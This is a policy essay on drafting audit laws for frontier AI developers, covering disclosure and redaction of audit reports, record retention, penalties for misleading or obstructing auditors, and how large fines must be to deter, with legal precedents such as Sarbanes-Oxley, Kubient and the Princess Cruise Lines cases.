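Ajeya Cotra of METR argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that outside investigators should publish as much of their evidence as possible. Cotra wants other scientists to be able to read a report and form their own view, without having to trust the investigators' judgement on hard questions. Publication also lets outsiders spot investigators who are too friendly to the company. And companies learn about each other's safety methods mainly from public documents, because sharing details privately with a competitor is socially and legally difficult.

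The last point conflicts with Anthropic's reason for the redactions, since details that help a rival make its models safer may also help it build them faster. That conflict was hard to avoid in the study of research speed, because the evidence was largely about how Anthropic trains its models. It should arise less often in a compliance audit, because an auditor can usually report that executives released a model after a failed test without revealing how the company trained it. A developer that redacts as much of a compliance report as Anthropic did of METR's study should have to explain why.

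Britain's Parliament has also asked for the missing evidence. On November 27, Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons committee on business and science, wrote to Anthropic about the redactions. Pip White, Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, refused to supply the unredacted report. White (2026), in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, conceded that the redactions make METR's work hard for others to verify and called this "a trade-off". Byrne (2026) replied the same day, in a letter with the same title, that the case for keeping material from the public does not rule out showing it to a committee in confidence. He asked for a confidential copy by December 11.

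Drafters would do well to adopt Byrne's distinction. Competitors can't use a report they never see, so the fear of helping them is a strong reason not to publish a report but a much weaker reason not to give a public authority a confidential copy. In the US, Mowshowitz accepts the redactions as a condition of getting the report at all, but backs the journalist Kelsey Piper's proposal that Congress subpoena Anthropic. An audit law could spare officials this kind of bargaining by naming in advance who gets the full text.

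### Keeping a full report secret

Security is a serious reason not to send full reports to state offices. A good audit report may explain where a developer's defences against theft are weak, or which safeguards fail and how. Attorneys general routinely handle confidential evidence, but few of their offices are built to keep out foreign intelligence services. If twenty states passed audit laws, twenty offices might each store reports on every large developer, and a thief would need to break into only the least secure one.

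Public-records laws add another risk. They generally protect trade secrets, but a developer may have to contest each request, and the outcome can be uncertain. A specific exemption for the full report and any working papers, like the one in Illinois, addresses this risk. It should be narrow enough that the public can still find out that a report exists, when the state received it, who wrote it and what grounds the developer gave for its redactions. It also should not prevent the attorney general from using the report in court, where a judge can seal the sensitive parts.

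A law can reduce the remaining risks of hacking and leaks by having officials read the full report in a secure room, with no copy in the state's files. The government or a neutral host should run the room, because a developer running it would know which pages officials spent time on. Officials must also be able to take notes and demand a copy of any passage they need for an investigation. Otherwise, an attorney general could read clear evidence of a violation but have nothing to present in court.

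The law can instead have every full report sent to one agency with cleared staff and secure systems, which would pass the relevant parts to an attorney general when they suggest a violation. This keeps the reports in one secure place, with people who can understand them. But it also lets the agency withhold findings from the attorney general. Requiring the agency to refer every material deviation within a fixed period would help, as would letting the attorney general inspect the full report at the agency's offices. For a single state such as Illinois, one agency and this right of inspection are probably enough. If many states adopt audit laws, a shared federal store would be safer, provided that state officials keep the right to read the reports.

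In either case, the auditor can reduce the problem by putting the most dangerous technical details in a separate annex. Most of a compliance report is dates, promises, decisions and names, which an ordinary government office can protect well enough.

### What the public summary must state

Most people will read only the summary, so a developer that has to publish a "high-level summary" has every reason to keep it vague. The auditor should write it, or at least certify that it is a fair account of the report. It should state:

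- the period and the models that the audit covered, including any models left out
- each material deviation, with the promise or legal duty, what the company did, and whether it has fixed the problem
- any limit on the auditor's work, such as documents refused, interviews denied or a ban on taking notes
- how strong the evidence was, separately from the conclusion
- whether redactions removed anything important to the conclusions, and on what grounds
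- any point on which the auditor and the developer still disagree

The entry on evidence is there because of cases like METR's May review, in which METR agreed with Anthropic's conclusion but not with the company's argument for it. A summary that reported only the agreement would have misled readers.

All of this can be stated briefly without revealing secrets. For the bioweapons example, the entry might read: "The framework bars release of any model that scores above the limit on the biological weapons test. One of the four models released in 2028 scored above it. The chief executive approved the release two days later, and the model remains on sale. The developer refused our request for the emails about that decision, so we could not establish the reasons for it. The developer disputes that the limit applied to this model."

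## Deciding what is kept, by whom and for how long

Anyone can save a copy of a published audit summary, but the material behind it stays with the developer and its auditor, and either may have reasons to delete it. This material consists of the unredacted report, the passages the developer removed from its public documents, the auditor's working papers, and the developer's own evidence, such as test results, logs, emails about releases and each dated version of the framework.

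| Record | SB 1047 | Illinois Act | California's AB 1405 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unredacted report | Developer keeps it while the model is available, plus 5 years | Developer keeps it while "a frontier model" is deployed, plus 5 years | Auditor keeps it for at least 10 years |
| Redacted material | Same period, as part of the full report and protocol | Developer keeps it for 5 years | No separate rule |
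| Developer's evidence | Same period, for test records and every version of the protocol | No rule | Only what the auditor needs to support its results |
| Working papers | No rule | No rule | Auditor keeps those that support its results for at least 10 years |

Because of the gap the Illinois General Assembly left in the third row, a developer could delete the logs of a failed test in December 2028, a month before the auditor arrives, without breaking any retention rule in the Act. The auditor could criticise the missing logs as a failure of internal controls, but could not report what they contained. SB 1047 would have required a developer to keep its test records but not the model's weights, and without the weights nobody can rerun a test on a withdrawn model.

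### Old records and the time limit for suing

Records may be needed years after they are made. An employee may leave the company in 2032 and tell the attorney general that executives overruled a failed test in 2028. An auditor may want to know whether a problem that the company reported as fixed three years ago has come back. After a disaster, a court will ask what the developer knew when it released the model. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1405* (2025) describes audits as creating a "paper trail" on whether companies exercised reasonable care, which can count in a developer's favor as much as against it. The auditor's working papers also let a regulator check whether the audit was done properly.

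Records are of little use to a prosecutor once the deadline for suing has passed. California generally allows one year to sue over a penalty owed to the state, according to Public.Law's *Code of Civil Procedure section 340*. An attorney general who learned in 2032 of a violation from 2028 could well be too late to seek a fine, even if every document had been kept.

Illinois, by contrast, may set no deadline for the attorney general to seek a penalty. The state's usual limit is two years for a "statutory penalty" and five years for claims that no other limit covers, as an Illinois Supreme Court opinion in the Caselaw Access Project explains. But another opinion, on the Illinois Courts website, holds that a time limit does not bind a public body asserting a right of the general public unless the statute expressly applies to the government. That case concerned the recovery of public money, so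 a court might treat a penalty differently. If the same rule applies, the attorney general would still, in practice, need to act before the developer deletes its records.

A drafter should therefore set both periods in the same law and make the retention period a year or two longer than the time for suing. Otherwise, the attorney general could sue on the last permitted day and find that the evidence was already gone. The EU comes close to this arrangement, since the Commission normally has at most ten years to impose a fine and signatories to the Code keep their main records for ten.

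### What Congress did after Enron

Much of US law on keeping audit records comes from the collapse of Enron in 2001, when its auditor, Arthur Andersen, shredded documents about the company. *Document Destruction after Enron* (2005) says that prosecutors only narrowly won a conviction against Andersen in 2002, and that "generous loopholes" in the obstruction laws let other companies shred evidence without serious consequences. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005 because the jury instructions did not require proof that the firm knew it was doing wrong. By then, Congress had created two new crimes in section 802 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002.

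The narrower crime is in 18 U.S.C. 1520, which the Department of Justice quotes on its website. An accountant who audits a public company must keep the working papers for five years from the end of the fiscal period in which the audit finished. An accountant who knowingly and willfully violates this duty faces up to ten years in prison, according to FindLaw's *Destruction of corporate audit records*. The main advantage of a specific duty to keep records is that the prosecutor doesn't have to prove that the accountant wanted to obstruct an investigation.

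The wider crime, in 18 U.S.C. 1519, is knowingly destroying, altering or falsifying a record with intent to impede a federal investigation or the proper administration of a federal matter. The maximum sentence is 20 years. The text on GovInfo also covers acts "in relation to or contemplation of" such a matter, so a company can commit the crime before any investigation begins.

Neither crime gives an AI audit much protection today. Section 1520 covers only accountants who audit companies' finances. Section 1519 requires a link to a federal agency, which an audit required only by state law would usually lack, so state laws need their own penalty for destroying records. If the FRONTIER Act passed, section 1519 would probably protect its audit records without new wording, because federal officials would administer the law.

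Congress also told the SEC to write detailed rules, and the SEC issued Rule 2-06 of Regulation S-X, which requires auditors to keep their records for seven years after they finish an audit. The SEC had proposed five years. Its *Retention of Records Relevant to Audits and Reviews* (2003) shows that it chose seven because Sarbanes-Oxley also told the new accounting oversight board to require seven years for many of the same papers, and the SEC wanted to avoid having two periods. The figure had little to do with how long fraud takes to surface, and the SEC's reason for choosing it does not apply to an AI law.

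The rule's requirement to keep conflicting evidence is more worth copying. Under the current text in eCFR's *Retention of audit and review records*, auditors must keep documents on a significant matter even if they are inconsistent with the final conclusions. That includes records of how colleagues resolved a difference in professional judgement. An association of state accountancy boards had told the SEC that staff from attorneys general's offices often complained of receiving only the papers that supported the final report. In an AI audit, the same rule would require auditors to keep a junior colleague's memo arguing that a test finished after the model's release, even if the lead auditor disagreed.

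The SEC first proposed that auditors keep anything that might "cast doubt" on their conclusions. Accounting firms objected that this could include typing errors and passing remarks, so the SEC limited the rule to significant matters. It estimated that the rule would add about 15,000 hours of work across the profession, worth $1.65 million. One large firm warned that its retention costs of about $4.5 million would double if it had to keep all the financial data it received from clients. The SEC replied that auditors didn't have to copy everything they examined on a client's premises.

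The SEC also considered making the client keep whatever the auditor had examined. It dropped the idea after commenters objected that companies could not track which documents the auditor had used. The lack of such a rule matters less in finance, where public companies have to keep accounting records anyway, but Illinois has no similar duty for a developer's test logs. Tracking is easier in an AI audit if the auditor reads everything on a system the developer controls, because the system can log each file the auditor opens. The law can then require the developer to keep those files.

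### The ten-year rule in AB 1405

California's AB 1405 requires registered AI auditors to keep, for at least ten years, both the documents they give to the company under audit and the documentation needed to show the basis of their results, according to the final text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). Licensed accountants are exempt from some of the law's other rules, but not from this one. The bill as introduced in February 2025 would have required auditors to keep only the documents they gave to the company, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 1405* (2025). An April amendment added the supporting documentation. The bill stalled in committee that August, as LegiScan's *Legislative Research* records, but became law in 2026.

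Earlier versions covered only audits that a state statute required. The final law covers any audit of the internal controls, processes or systems that an AI system or model needs "for compliance with state law". From 2029, the ten-year rule would therefore apply when a developer hires an auditor to check its compliance with SB 53, even though California doesn't require that audit.

An Illinois audit may fall outside the rule, because "state law" in a California statute most likely means California law. AB 1405 also provides that it does not affect the conduct of audits required by statutes that become operative before its "effective dates", and the Illinois audit duty begins a year before California's registration requirement.

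The ten-year rule has other weaknesses. It doesn't specify when the ten years begin, and an auditor could throw away the junior colleague's memo because it isn't "necessary to demonstrate the basis" of the results. An auditor that destroys its papers can lose its registration, though that means little to a firm that is closing down. The state can also refer the case to the attorney general, but AB 1405 sets no fine.

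California's older rules for accountants deal with the first two problems. *Retention Period for Audit Documentation*, in the California Code of Regulations, starts the period on the date of the report and requires accountants to keep papers whether or not they support the conclusions. If an investigation or disciplinary case is still open when the period ends, the accountant can't destroy anything until the state board gives written notice that it has closed. An AI law needs a similar hold, or a developer under investigation could wait until the retention period ended and then destroy its records.

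### One report with several end dates

The developer in the earlier example, which released a model despite a failed bioweapons test in 2028, receives the audit report on March 1, 2029 and withdraws the model in June 2030. The table shows how long each rule would require someone to keep the report, treating the financial-audit rule as if it applied to AI.

| Rule | Clock starts | Retention ends |
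|---|---|---|
| The covered model plus 5 years (SB 1047) | June 2030 | June 2035 |
| A frontier model plus 5 years (Illinois), if the phrase means this model | June 2030 | June 2035 |
| A frontier model plus 5 years (Illinois), if the phrase means any frontier model | When the developer has none deployed | 5 years later, or never |
| 7 years from the end of the audit (Rule 2-06) | March 2029 | March 2036 |
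| At least 10 years (AB 1405), if the clock starts with the report | March 2029 | March 2039 |

Law firms already disagree about how long the Illinois wording requires records to be kept. Levi and colleagues read it as the life of the model plus five years, while DLA Piper (2026) reads it as the time during which the developer deploys any frontier model, plus five years. On DLA Piper's reading, a company that kept a frontier model on the market continuously until June 2045 would have to keep the 2029 report until June 2050.

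That would suit an investigator, but the end date would depend on products unrelated to the audit. It could also come sooner than expected. If all of the company's later models took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, the company could argue that it stopped deploying frontier models in June 2030, even if the later models were more capable.

Tying the period to one model can also make it too short. If the developer had withdrawn the model in November 2028, before the report existed, it could have deleted the report in November 2033, less than five years after receiving it. A better clause would require the developer to keep the report until ten years after the auditor signs it or five years after the developer withdraws the last model it covers, whichever is later. If the auditor signed on March 1, 2029, the developer in the example would have to keep the report until March 1, 2039.

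### Working papers that cannot leave the building

Illinois lets a developer restrict note-taking and the removal of documents, but it also requires audits to follow generally accepted auditing standards. In finance, those standards require the auditor to document the procedures, evidence and conclusions, and the SEC warned that significant work without documentation would generally violate either the standards or Rule 2-06. An Illinois auditor who obeys a strict security protocol may therefore fail to meet the Act's standard. If AB 1405 also applied, the auditor would have to keep for ten years papers that the developer had forbidden it to remove.

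The developer has reason to fear leaks, since a small audit firm may be easier to hack than a large AI company. But a ban on taking notes is stricter than necessary, because the notes can stay in the building. A drafter should remove "note taking" from the list of permitted restrictions and then decide where sensitive papers are kept.

One option is sealed storage on the developer's premises. The auditor puts its notes and a copy of every document it relied on into an encrypted archive. The auditor keeps the key and sends the regulator a digital fingerprint of the archive, so the developer can't read the papers or alter them unnoticed. The developer could still destroy the archive or lose it in a bankruptcy, so the law would have to make losing it a violation in itself.

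Under escrow, a neutral custodian stores the encrypted archive, while the auditor or the regulator holds the key. The developer can no longer destroy the papers, and a thief would need both the archive and the key. But sensitive material leaves the developer's premises, and a custodian that served several developers would attract spies.

Most working papers need neither arrangement. The auditor could take away its interview notes, its reasoning and an index giving the title, date and fingerprint of each document it read. In the bioweapons example, the auditor could take the score and the emails about the release, while the test questions and answers stayed in sealed storage. Dividing the papers this way is probably the best default, with escrow for sensitive documents that support a finding of a material deviation, since the developer has most reason to get rid of those.

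The law also has to specify who can see the records. The 2025 version of AB 1405 let auditors disclose confidential information under a subpoena, in response to a regulator's official inquiry, or to defend themselves in a case brought by the company they had audited. The final version has no such list, which leaves much to the contract between the developer and the auditor. An audit law should include those three grounds and also allow disclosure to the developer's next auditor, who otherwise can't check whether last year's problems have returned.

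## Protecting the auditor from obstruction and false statements

Long retention periods preserve only what the auditor managed to obtain. If an engineer tells the auditor that a test finished in May when it finished in June, the working papers will show May for as long as anyone keeps them.

Lying to some auditors is already a crime, such as those who check the accounts of listed companies. But the general criminal laws mostly protect the government, so they may not cover lies to an AI developer's auditor, which is a private firm working for a private client.

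### Whom the general crimes protect

The main US federal law on lying outside court is 18 U.S.C. 1001. It punishes anyone who knowingly and willfully makes a materially false statement, uses a document they know to contain one, or conceals a material fact by a "trick, scheme, or device". The maximum sentence is normally five years in prison. The law applies only to matters within the federal government's jurisdiction, so it ordinarily does not cover an audit under the Illinois Act. The federal crime of destroying records ordinarily does not cover such an audit either.

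The FRONTIER Act would better protect auditors from false statements. Section 1001 doesn't require the lie to be told to a federal official, so a prosecutor could argue that lying to a private auditor under a federal audit law falls within the jurisdiction of the department that administers that law. The argument might well succeed, but the defence would contest it, and a sentence added to the bill could settle the question.

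A related statute, 18 U.S.C. 1516, deals specifically with audits but covers only obstruction of a "Federal auditor". The text on GovInfo defines this as someone employed, including under a contract, to perform an audit or quality inspection "for or on behalf of the United States". Anyone who tries to influence, obstruct or impede such an auditor again faces up to five years in prison. The prosecutor must prove intent to deceive or defraud the United States, and the audit must generally concern someone who receives more than $100,000 a year in federal contracts or grants.

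A frontier developer with government customers could easily pass the $100,000 threshold, but the auditor it hires to satisfy an audit mandate works for the developer, not for the United States. Section 1516 might apply if a federal agency hired the auditor and billed the developer, which is a small reason to have the agency sign the contract. Prosecutors seldom use the section, though. *Obstruction of Federal audit*, from TRAC, a research group that compiles federal court data, reports 2 convictions so far for fiscal year 2026. TRAC's *Statements or entries generally* reports 190 under section 1001.

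Contract law doesn't help much either. A developer can promise to answer its auditor honestly, but only the auditor could sue if the developer broke that promise, and it would have to sue its own client over a loss that is hard to measure. The Illinois ban on false statements covers some lies to an auditor but not refusals or threats, and the EU's fines for misleading answers apply only to answers given to the Commission.

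### Four laws that go further

| Law | Whom it protects | Forbidden conduct | State of mind | Who is liable | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sarbanes-Oxley section 303 and SEC Rule 13b2-2 | Auditors of accounts filed with the SEC | False statements and misleading omissions; coercing, manipulating, misleading or fraudulently influencing the auditor | Knew or should have known, for improper influence | Officers and directors; for improper influence, also people acting under their direction | For an individual's willful violation, 20 years in prison and a $5 million fine |
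| UK Companies Act 2006, sections 499 and 501 | Company auditors | False or misleading statements; failing to answer without delay | Knowing or reckless for statements; none for delay | Anyone who makes the statement; anyone the auditor may question | 2 years in prison for statements; a £1,000 fine for delay |
| 21 U.S.C. 384d(e) (food) | Accredited private food-safety auditors | False statements, as in section 1001 | Knowing and willful | Staff and agents of the audited company | 5 years in prison |
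| 21 U.S.C. 351(j) (drugs) | Government inspectors | Delaying, denying, limiting or refusing an inspection | None | Anyone who sells the product | Seizure of the product; generally 1 year in prison for a first offence, 3 with intent to defraud |

Section 303, which Congress passed after Enron, bans officers and directors from misleading or pressuring an auditor "for the purpose of" making the accounts materially misleading. The SEC dropped this purpose test from the rule that implements the section. Its *Improper Influence on Conduct of Audits* (2003) gives the example of an officer who forces the auditor to skip a procedure because it would expose the officer's own embezzlement. That officer might escape liability under the purpose test, because they want to keep the money and may not care whether the accounts are misleading. The rule instead uses a negligence standard, under which the test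 is whether the officer knew or should have known that the accounts could end up misleading.

Similar cases would arise at AI companies. A product manager with no wish to distort the audit report may keep the auditor away from the test logs because the launch is on Friday and nobody has time. An AI statute should set the negligence standard itself, to avoid the objection several commenters made to the SEC that Congress had required fraudulent intent.

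A person can act "under the direction" of an officer without working for them, so the rule can also cover a customer who confirms a fake sale, an outside lawyer who pressures the auditor, or even another partner at the audit firm. It covers failed attempts and some offers made before the auditor starts work, such as a contract that depends on a clean report. Because a violation counts as an illegal act under section 10A of the Securities Exchange Act, an auditor who discovers one must follow that section's reporting steps.

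The rule, as published on FindLaw, bans officers and directors from making materially false statements to the auditor and from misleading the auditor by leaving out facts. Oddly, it covers other employees only when they act under an officer's or director's direction, so an employee who lies to the auditor on their own initiative doesn't break it.

Only the SEC can enforce section 303 in civil cases, as FindLaw's *Improper influence on conduct of audits* shows. Dorsey's *Sarbanes-Oxley Update* (2003) lists the possible results as cease-and-desist orders, injunctions, and civil or criminal penalties. Section 32(a) of the Securities Exchange Act sets the maximum prison sentence at 20 years.

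In the UK, *Companies Act 2006, Section 499* (2006) gives the auditor access to the company's books "at all times" and lets them require whatever information they think necessary from officers, employees, UK subsidiaries and people who have since left. Legally privileged material stays protected. Section 501, set out in *Auditor's rights to information*, makes it a crime to knowingly or recklessly give a false answer. Failing to answer without delay is a lesser crime, unless doing so was not reasonably practicable. The auditor can also ask a court for an injunction. Neither section deals with threats to the auditor.

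These sections look strong on paper, but ICAEW's *Tougher action must be taken against those who mislead auditors*, an opinion article from the chartered accountants' institute, says they are almost never enforced successfully. The article blames low penalties, vague written assurances from directors and, above all, section 499(3), which stops prosecutors from using a person's answers to the auditor against them in most criminal trials. Section 499(3) doesn't explain much, though, because it makes an exception for prosecutions under section 501. The low penalties are a more likely reason, since a prosecutor with good evidence of an accounting scandal will usually charge fraud instead.

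The food-safety clause is the simplest of the four. Congress extended an existing crime by providing that a statement by a company's employee or agent to an accredited private auditor "shall be subject to section 1001", the federal law on false statements, according to the text on GovInfo. It did the same for the auditor's statements to the government. A federal AI bill could copy this wording almost unchanged. A state can't extend a federal crime, but it can apply its own law on false statements to officials in the same way. Either version would have to specify which auditors it protects, and California's could cover those on the state's new register.

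The drug rule protects government inspectors, but its wording would suit private auditors too. FDA's *Circumstances that Constitute Delaying, Denying, Limiting, or Refusing* explains that a drug counts as adulterated if the factory's owner, operator or agent "delays, denies, or limits" an inspection, or refuses to permit one. Nobody has to prove that the drug is bad or that the company meant to hide anything. The authorities can then seize the drug under the U.S. Code's *Seizure* (2017). Refusing entry or access to required records is also an offence, according to the text on GovInfo.

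Congress gave foreign food factories 24 hours to let inspectors in after a request, unless both sides agree on another period. If a factory misses the deadline, the United States refuses its food at the border.

### Fake test results at Kubient

One case under Rule 13b2-2 closely resembles what an AI auditor might face, because the documents that misled the auditor were fake test results. Kubient, a small advertising company, sold a tool called KAI that it said used AI to detect fraud. According to *Former CEO Of Kubient, Inc. Sentenced To Prison*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of New York, chief executive Paul Roberts had employees write KAI reports from invented numbers. Roberts used the reports to convince the auditors that Kubient had earned $1.3 million, over 94% of the 2020 revenue it reported when it first sold shares to the public.

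The SEC's *Complaint for Injunctive and Other Relief* (2024) alleges that the finance chief, Joshua Weiss, noticed that the amount of data in the reports didn't match the invoices, so he changed the reports to match and emailed them to the auditor. Nine months later, an employee who had helped develop KAI found that the data in the test folders came from other customers, and told the chair of the audit committee. The SEC alleges that neither Weiss nor the chair told the auditor. The committee met to discuss the problem in January 2021, and the chair allegedly left the auditor off the invitation list only for that meeting.

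Roberts pleaded guilty to securities fraud, and in March 2025 a judge sentenced him to a year and a day in prison. The SEC's *Paul D. Roberts, Joshua A. Weiss, and Grainne M. Coen* (2024) records that the agency had charged all three with breaking Rule 13b2-2, among other provisions. Weiss settled in July 2026 without admitting the allegations. The SEC's *Joshua A. Weiss* (2026) lists a $30,000 penalty, a three-year ban on serving as an officer or director of a public company, and a permanent injunction against further violations. He also lost the right to practise before the SEC as an accountant, though he can apply to regain it after a year.

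In May 2020, Weiss gave the auditor a memo stating that Kubient had received the customers' data. The SEC accepts that he was relying at the time on what Roberts had told him, but alleges that he left the memo uncorrected after he learned the truth. A ban on false statements could miss this, because a person can make a statement in good faith and discover the error months later. An AI law should therefore also require the developer to correct any statement to the auditor that it later learns was false.

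### Orders that protect one company's auditor

A regulator or court can also issue an order protecting an auditor after a company has broken the law. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) issued one against Facebook in 2019. According to the FTC (2019), the order bars Facebook from making any misrepresentation to the outside assessor who reviews its privacy programme every two years. The FTC can approve or remove the assessor, who must do its own fact-gathering, sampling and testing rather than rely primarily on what management tells it.

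The FTC's *Stipulated Order for Civil Penalty, Monetary Judgment, and Injunctive Relief* (2019) imposed a $5 billion penalty to settle claims that Facebook had violated an earlier order, from 2012, not claims that it had deceived an assessor. According to the FTC, a judge entered the order on April 23, 2020. Facebook knew from experience what violating an FTC order could cost, which probably gives the ban on misleading the assessor more weight than its short wording suggests.

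The case of the cruise company Princess shows how a company can undermine an audit without refusing the auditor anything. In April 2017 a court convicted Princess of dumping oil-contaminated waste at sea and covering it up. Princess paid $40 million and began five years of probation. An independent company had to audit ships across Princess's parent group, Carnival, with a court-appointed monitor overseeing the audits.

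Carnival then sent teams to ships ahead of the auditors without telling the court. *Princess Cruise Lines and its Parent Company Plead Guilty*, from the U.S. Department of Justice, reports that one purpose of these visits was to avoid bad findings. When the court learned of them in December 2017, Judge Patricia Seitz ordered the company to stop and added more inspections. The company started a second undisclosed programme shortly afterwards.

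On June 3, 2019 (the date given in EPOnline's *Carnival Cruise Lines Paying $20 Million Criminal Penalty for Probation Violations*, 2019), the judge ordered Princess and Carnival to pay $20 million after they admitted six violations of probation. Only two of the violations concerned the secret visits, so the penalty for the interference alone is unknown. The others included falsified training records and plastic thrown overboard. Carnival also had to pay for 15 extra audits a year, on top of about 37, and faced penalties of up to $10 million a day if it missed deadlines for reorganising its management.

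In January 2022, Princess again pleaded guilty to violating probation and paid another $1 million, according to *Princess Cruise Lines Pleads Guilty to Second Revocation of Probation*, from the U.S. Department of Justice. The company had failed to set up an independent office for internal investigations, and managers had affected and delayed draft findings. The monitor and the auditor blamed a culture of avoiding information that threatened the company's leaders.

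The secret visits are the hardest conduct here for a statute to handle, because companies should prepare for audits and preparation can fix real problems, such as a broken oil filter. An AI developer might likewise send a team through its release files a week before the auditor arrives. The audit is working if the team finds a missing sign-off and reports it, but not if the team writes a new one and dates it to last spring so that the file looks complete. The law can separate the two by requiring the developer to tell the auditor about any such review and to keep the original of every record the team changed. It would also help if the auditor chose some of the releases it examines without warning, as the food-safety law requires its private audits to be unannounced.

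### The elements of a clause for AI audits

A workable clause needs rules on access, pressure and honesty, and a separate standard of fault for individuals. It could read roughly as follows:

1. The developer must give the auditor any record, system or employee that the auditor requests in writing and reasonably considers necessary. It has five business days to do so or to list what it is withholding and why.
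2. The developer and anyone acting for it must not refuse, delay or limit this access without a ground that the law allows. They must not conceal evidence, or use threats or rewards to influence the audit's scope, findings or wording.
3. They must not make a materially false or misleading statement to the auditor, or leave out a fact that makes a statement misleading.
4. A developer that learns that it has given the auditor false information must correct it within five business days.
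5. The developer owes a civil penalty for any refusal or delay without a lawful ground. For other breaches, it owes one if it knew or should have known that its conduct could make the audit report materially misleading.
6. An individual is liable only for knowing or reckless conduct, or for directing someone else's.
7. The state doesn't have to prove that the attempt succeeded or that anyone was harmed.

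Provision 5 follows the drug law on refusals. Because a refusal is easy to see, the state need not prove anyone's state of mind. False statements vary more, so the provision applies the SEC's negligence standard to them, which does not penalize a company that took proper care. Provision 7 follows the SEC's rule and avoids the main weakness of SB 1047's fines.

An AI audit law should judge whether a false statement is material by its effect on the audit report rather than on the developer's financial statements. Under Rule 13b2-2, the test is whether the company's financial statements could mislead investors. A false account of how a developer tested its model for bioweapons risk may have no effect on revenue, so a clause that copied the SEC's wording would miss most of the conduct an AI auditor cares about.

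Drafters could also adopt section 499(3) of the UK Act, despite the criticism of it. It would encourage employees to answer, because prosecutors could not use their truthful answers against them in a criminal trial. It would weaken enforcement of an AI law very little, because most of the penalties in such a law are civil and the UK rule still allows a person's answers to be used in civil cases.

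### Three situations

An auditor might ask for the emails in which executives decided to release a model, and the developer might refuse, saying that the auditor doesn't need them and that some contain legal advice. Section 1001 doesn't cover a plain refusal. Rule 13b2-2 doesn't clearly cover one either, although the SEC accepted that withholding timely information could fall under the rule in some circumstances. UK law covers a refusal, but the maximum fine is £1,000.

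Under the draft clause, the developer has until the following Monday to hand over the emails or list them, marking the ones it says contain legal advice. A judge or the supervising agency then decides any dispute within, say, ten business days. Real legal advice stays protected, as it does in the UK, but a test result doesn't become secret just because someone copied a lawyer into the email. If the developer loses the dispute and still refuses, it owes the penalty, and the auditor records the refusal in the report.

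Suppose an engineer tells the auditor that the company ran all fourteen tests promised in its framework before release, when two finished a week after it. If the engineer invented the answer without orders from above, Rule 13b2-2 would not cover them. The UK offence would, because it applies to any person, and so would the Irish version in the Irish Statute Book's *Companies Act 2014* (2014), which extends to any employee.

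Under the draft clause, an engineer who knew about the late tests is personally liable. If the engineer trusted a company dashboard that usually worked, they are not liable, and the company probably isn't either. If managers had known for months that the dashboard showed wrong dates, the company is liable because it should have known. A manager who told the engineer what to say is liable whether or not the engineer is. If the company discovers the mistake afterwards, it has five business days to tell the auditor.

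A company's top lawyer might tell the lead auditor that another firm will do next year's audit if a finding stays in the report. Ordinary laws on false statements would not cover this threat, because the lawyer has not lied or withheld a document. The SEC lists threats to cancel an audit contract among the conduct that could break Rule 13b2-2, along with bribes, blackmail and attempts to remove a troublesome partner from the audit.

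Provision 2 covers the threat, but the threat would be hard to prove. Companies also replace auditors for good reasons, as the SEC acknowledged, and few lawyers would put such a threat in writing. A notice rule would help. It would require a developer that ends or doesn't renew an audit contract to give the regulator its reasons within five business days, and the departing auditor would send its own account. The law could also require the regulator's consent to dismiss an auditor during an audit. The auditor would still worry about next year's fee, but less so under a multi-year contract.

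### Will people stop talking to the auditor?

Some companies and advisers who commented on the SEC's rule warned that customers and suppliers would say less to auditors if a careless mistake could bring a penalty, and that companies would be less willing to debate accounting questions. The SEC replied that the rule changed little because it had long brought cases against people who negligently misled auditors. It added that it did not intend to punish honest and reasonable mistakes, or people who argued their side of an accounting question.

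The first part of that reply doesn't apply to AI, which has no long record of such cases. Engineers also have to answer questions that have no exact answer. For example, a careful engineer who is asked whether a model could help a novice make a pathogen may say "probably not" and turn out to be wrong. If that engineer fears a fine, the auditor will get a prepared statement from a lawyer instead. The SEC expected some companies to bring senior managers or lawyers into more of their conversations with auditors.

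This is the main reason to hold individuals liable only for knowing or reckless conduct. The clause should also state that an honest opinion is not a false statement merely because it proves wrong. It should let the auditor interview employees without their managers present, though an employee could still bring a personal lawyer. With these provisions, the engineers most likely to keep quiet are those who know something damaging, and they already had reasons to do so.

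### Is "reasonably necessary" too vague?

A developer might fairly complain that it can't tell which requests it has to obey. Illinois requires access to materials "reasonably necessary" for the audit but doesn't define the phrase, so an auditor could use it to ask for a model's weights or full training recipe. UK law avoids this dispute by letting the auditor decide what is necessary. That works for invoices, but it is riskier for weights and training recipes because the auditor's staff may soon join a competitor.

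The draft clause reduces the problem by having someone neutral decide disputes before any fine falls due. A developer that had a reasonable argument, lost, and then promptly complied should owe nothing. The law can also list what every auditor needs, so that the argument is only about the rest:

- every version of the framework
- logs and results of the tests it promises
- records of who approved each release, and when
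- internal reports of safety incidents
- earlier audit reports and the company's responses to them

A request for anything on the list would count as necessary unless the developer showed otherwise. For model weights and training methods, the auditor would have to explain in writing why it could not check compliance without them. The supervising agency could add examples as disputes arose, much as the FDA issued guidance on what counts as delaying or limiting an inspection.

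## Setting the size of a fine

A law that prohibits every way of skipping, blocking or misleading an audit can still have no effect if a developer finds it cheaper to pay the fine than to comply. Illinois caps the fine for a first missed audit at $1 million, which a company with $50 billion in annual revenue takes in about every ten and a half minutes.

### When a fine deters

The usual test comes from Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, an essay that first appeared in 1968. Gary Becker, an economist, assumed that people commit an offence when they expect to gain more from it than from the alternatives. If deterrence were the only aim, he wrote, the state could push the chance of conviction close to 1 and set the punishment above the gain. For a company that cares only about the average outcome, a fine deters when:

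p × F > G

Here p is the chance that the state catches and fines the developer, F is the fine, and G is what the developer gains from the breach. If p is one in four and the gain is $2 million, the fine has to exceed $8 million.

For an audit, p is found by multiplying the chances that an official learns of the breach, then decides to sue, and then wins. Anyone can see that an audit report is missing, so the chances for a skipped audit might be 95%, 60% and 90%, which makes p about 50%. If a developer quietly withholds some emails from its auditor, the chances might be 40%, 50% and 50%, which makes p 10%. These numbers are illustrations, since no frontier audit duty has started yet.

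F is the fine a court imposes, which may be well below the legal maximum. In Illinois, the amount depends on the severity of the violation, and a judge may not consider a missed audit severe.

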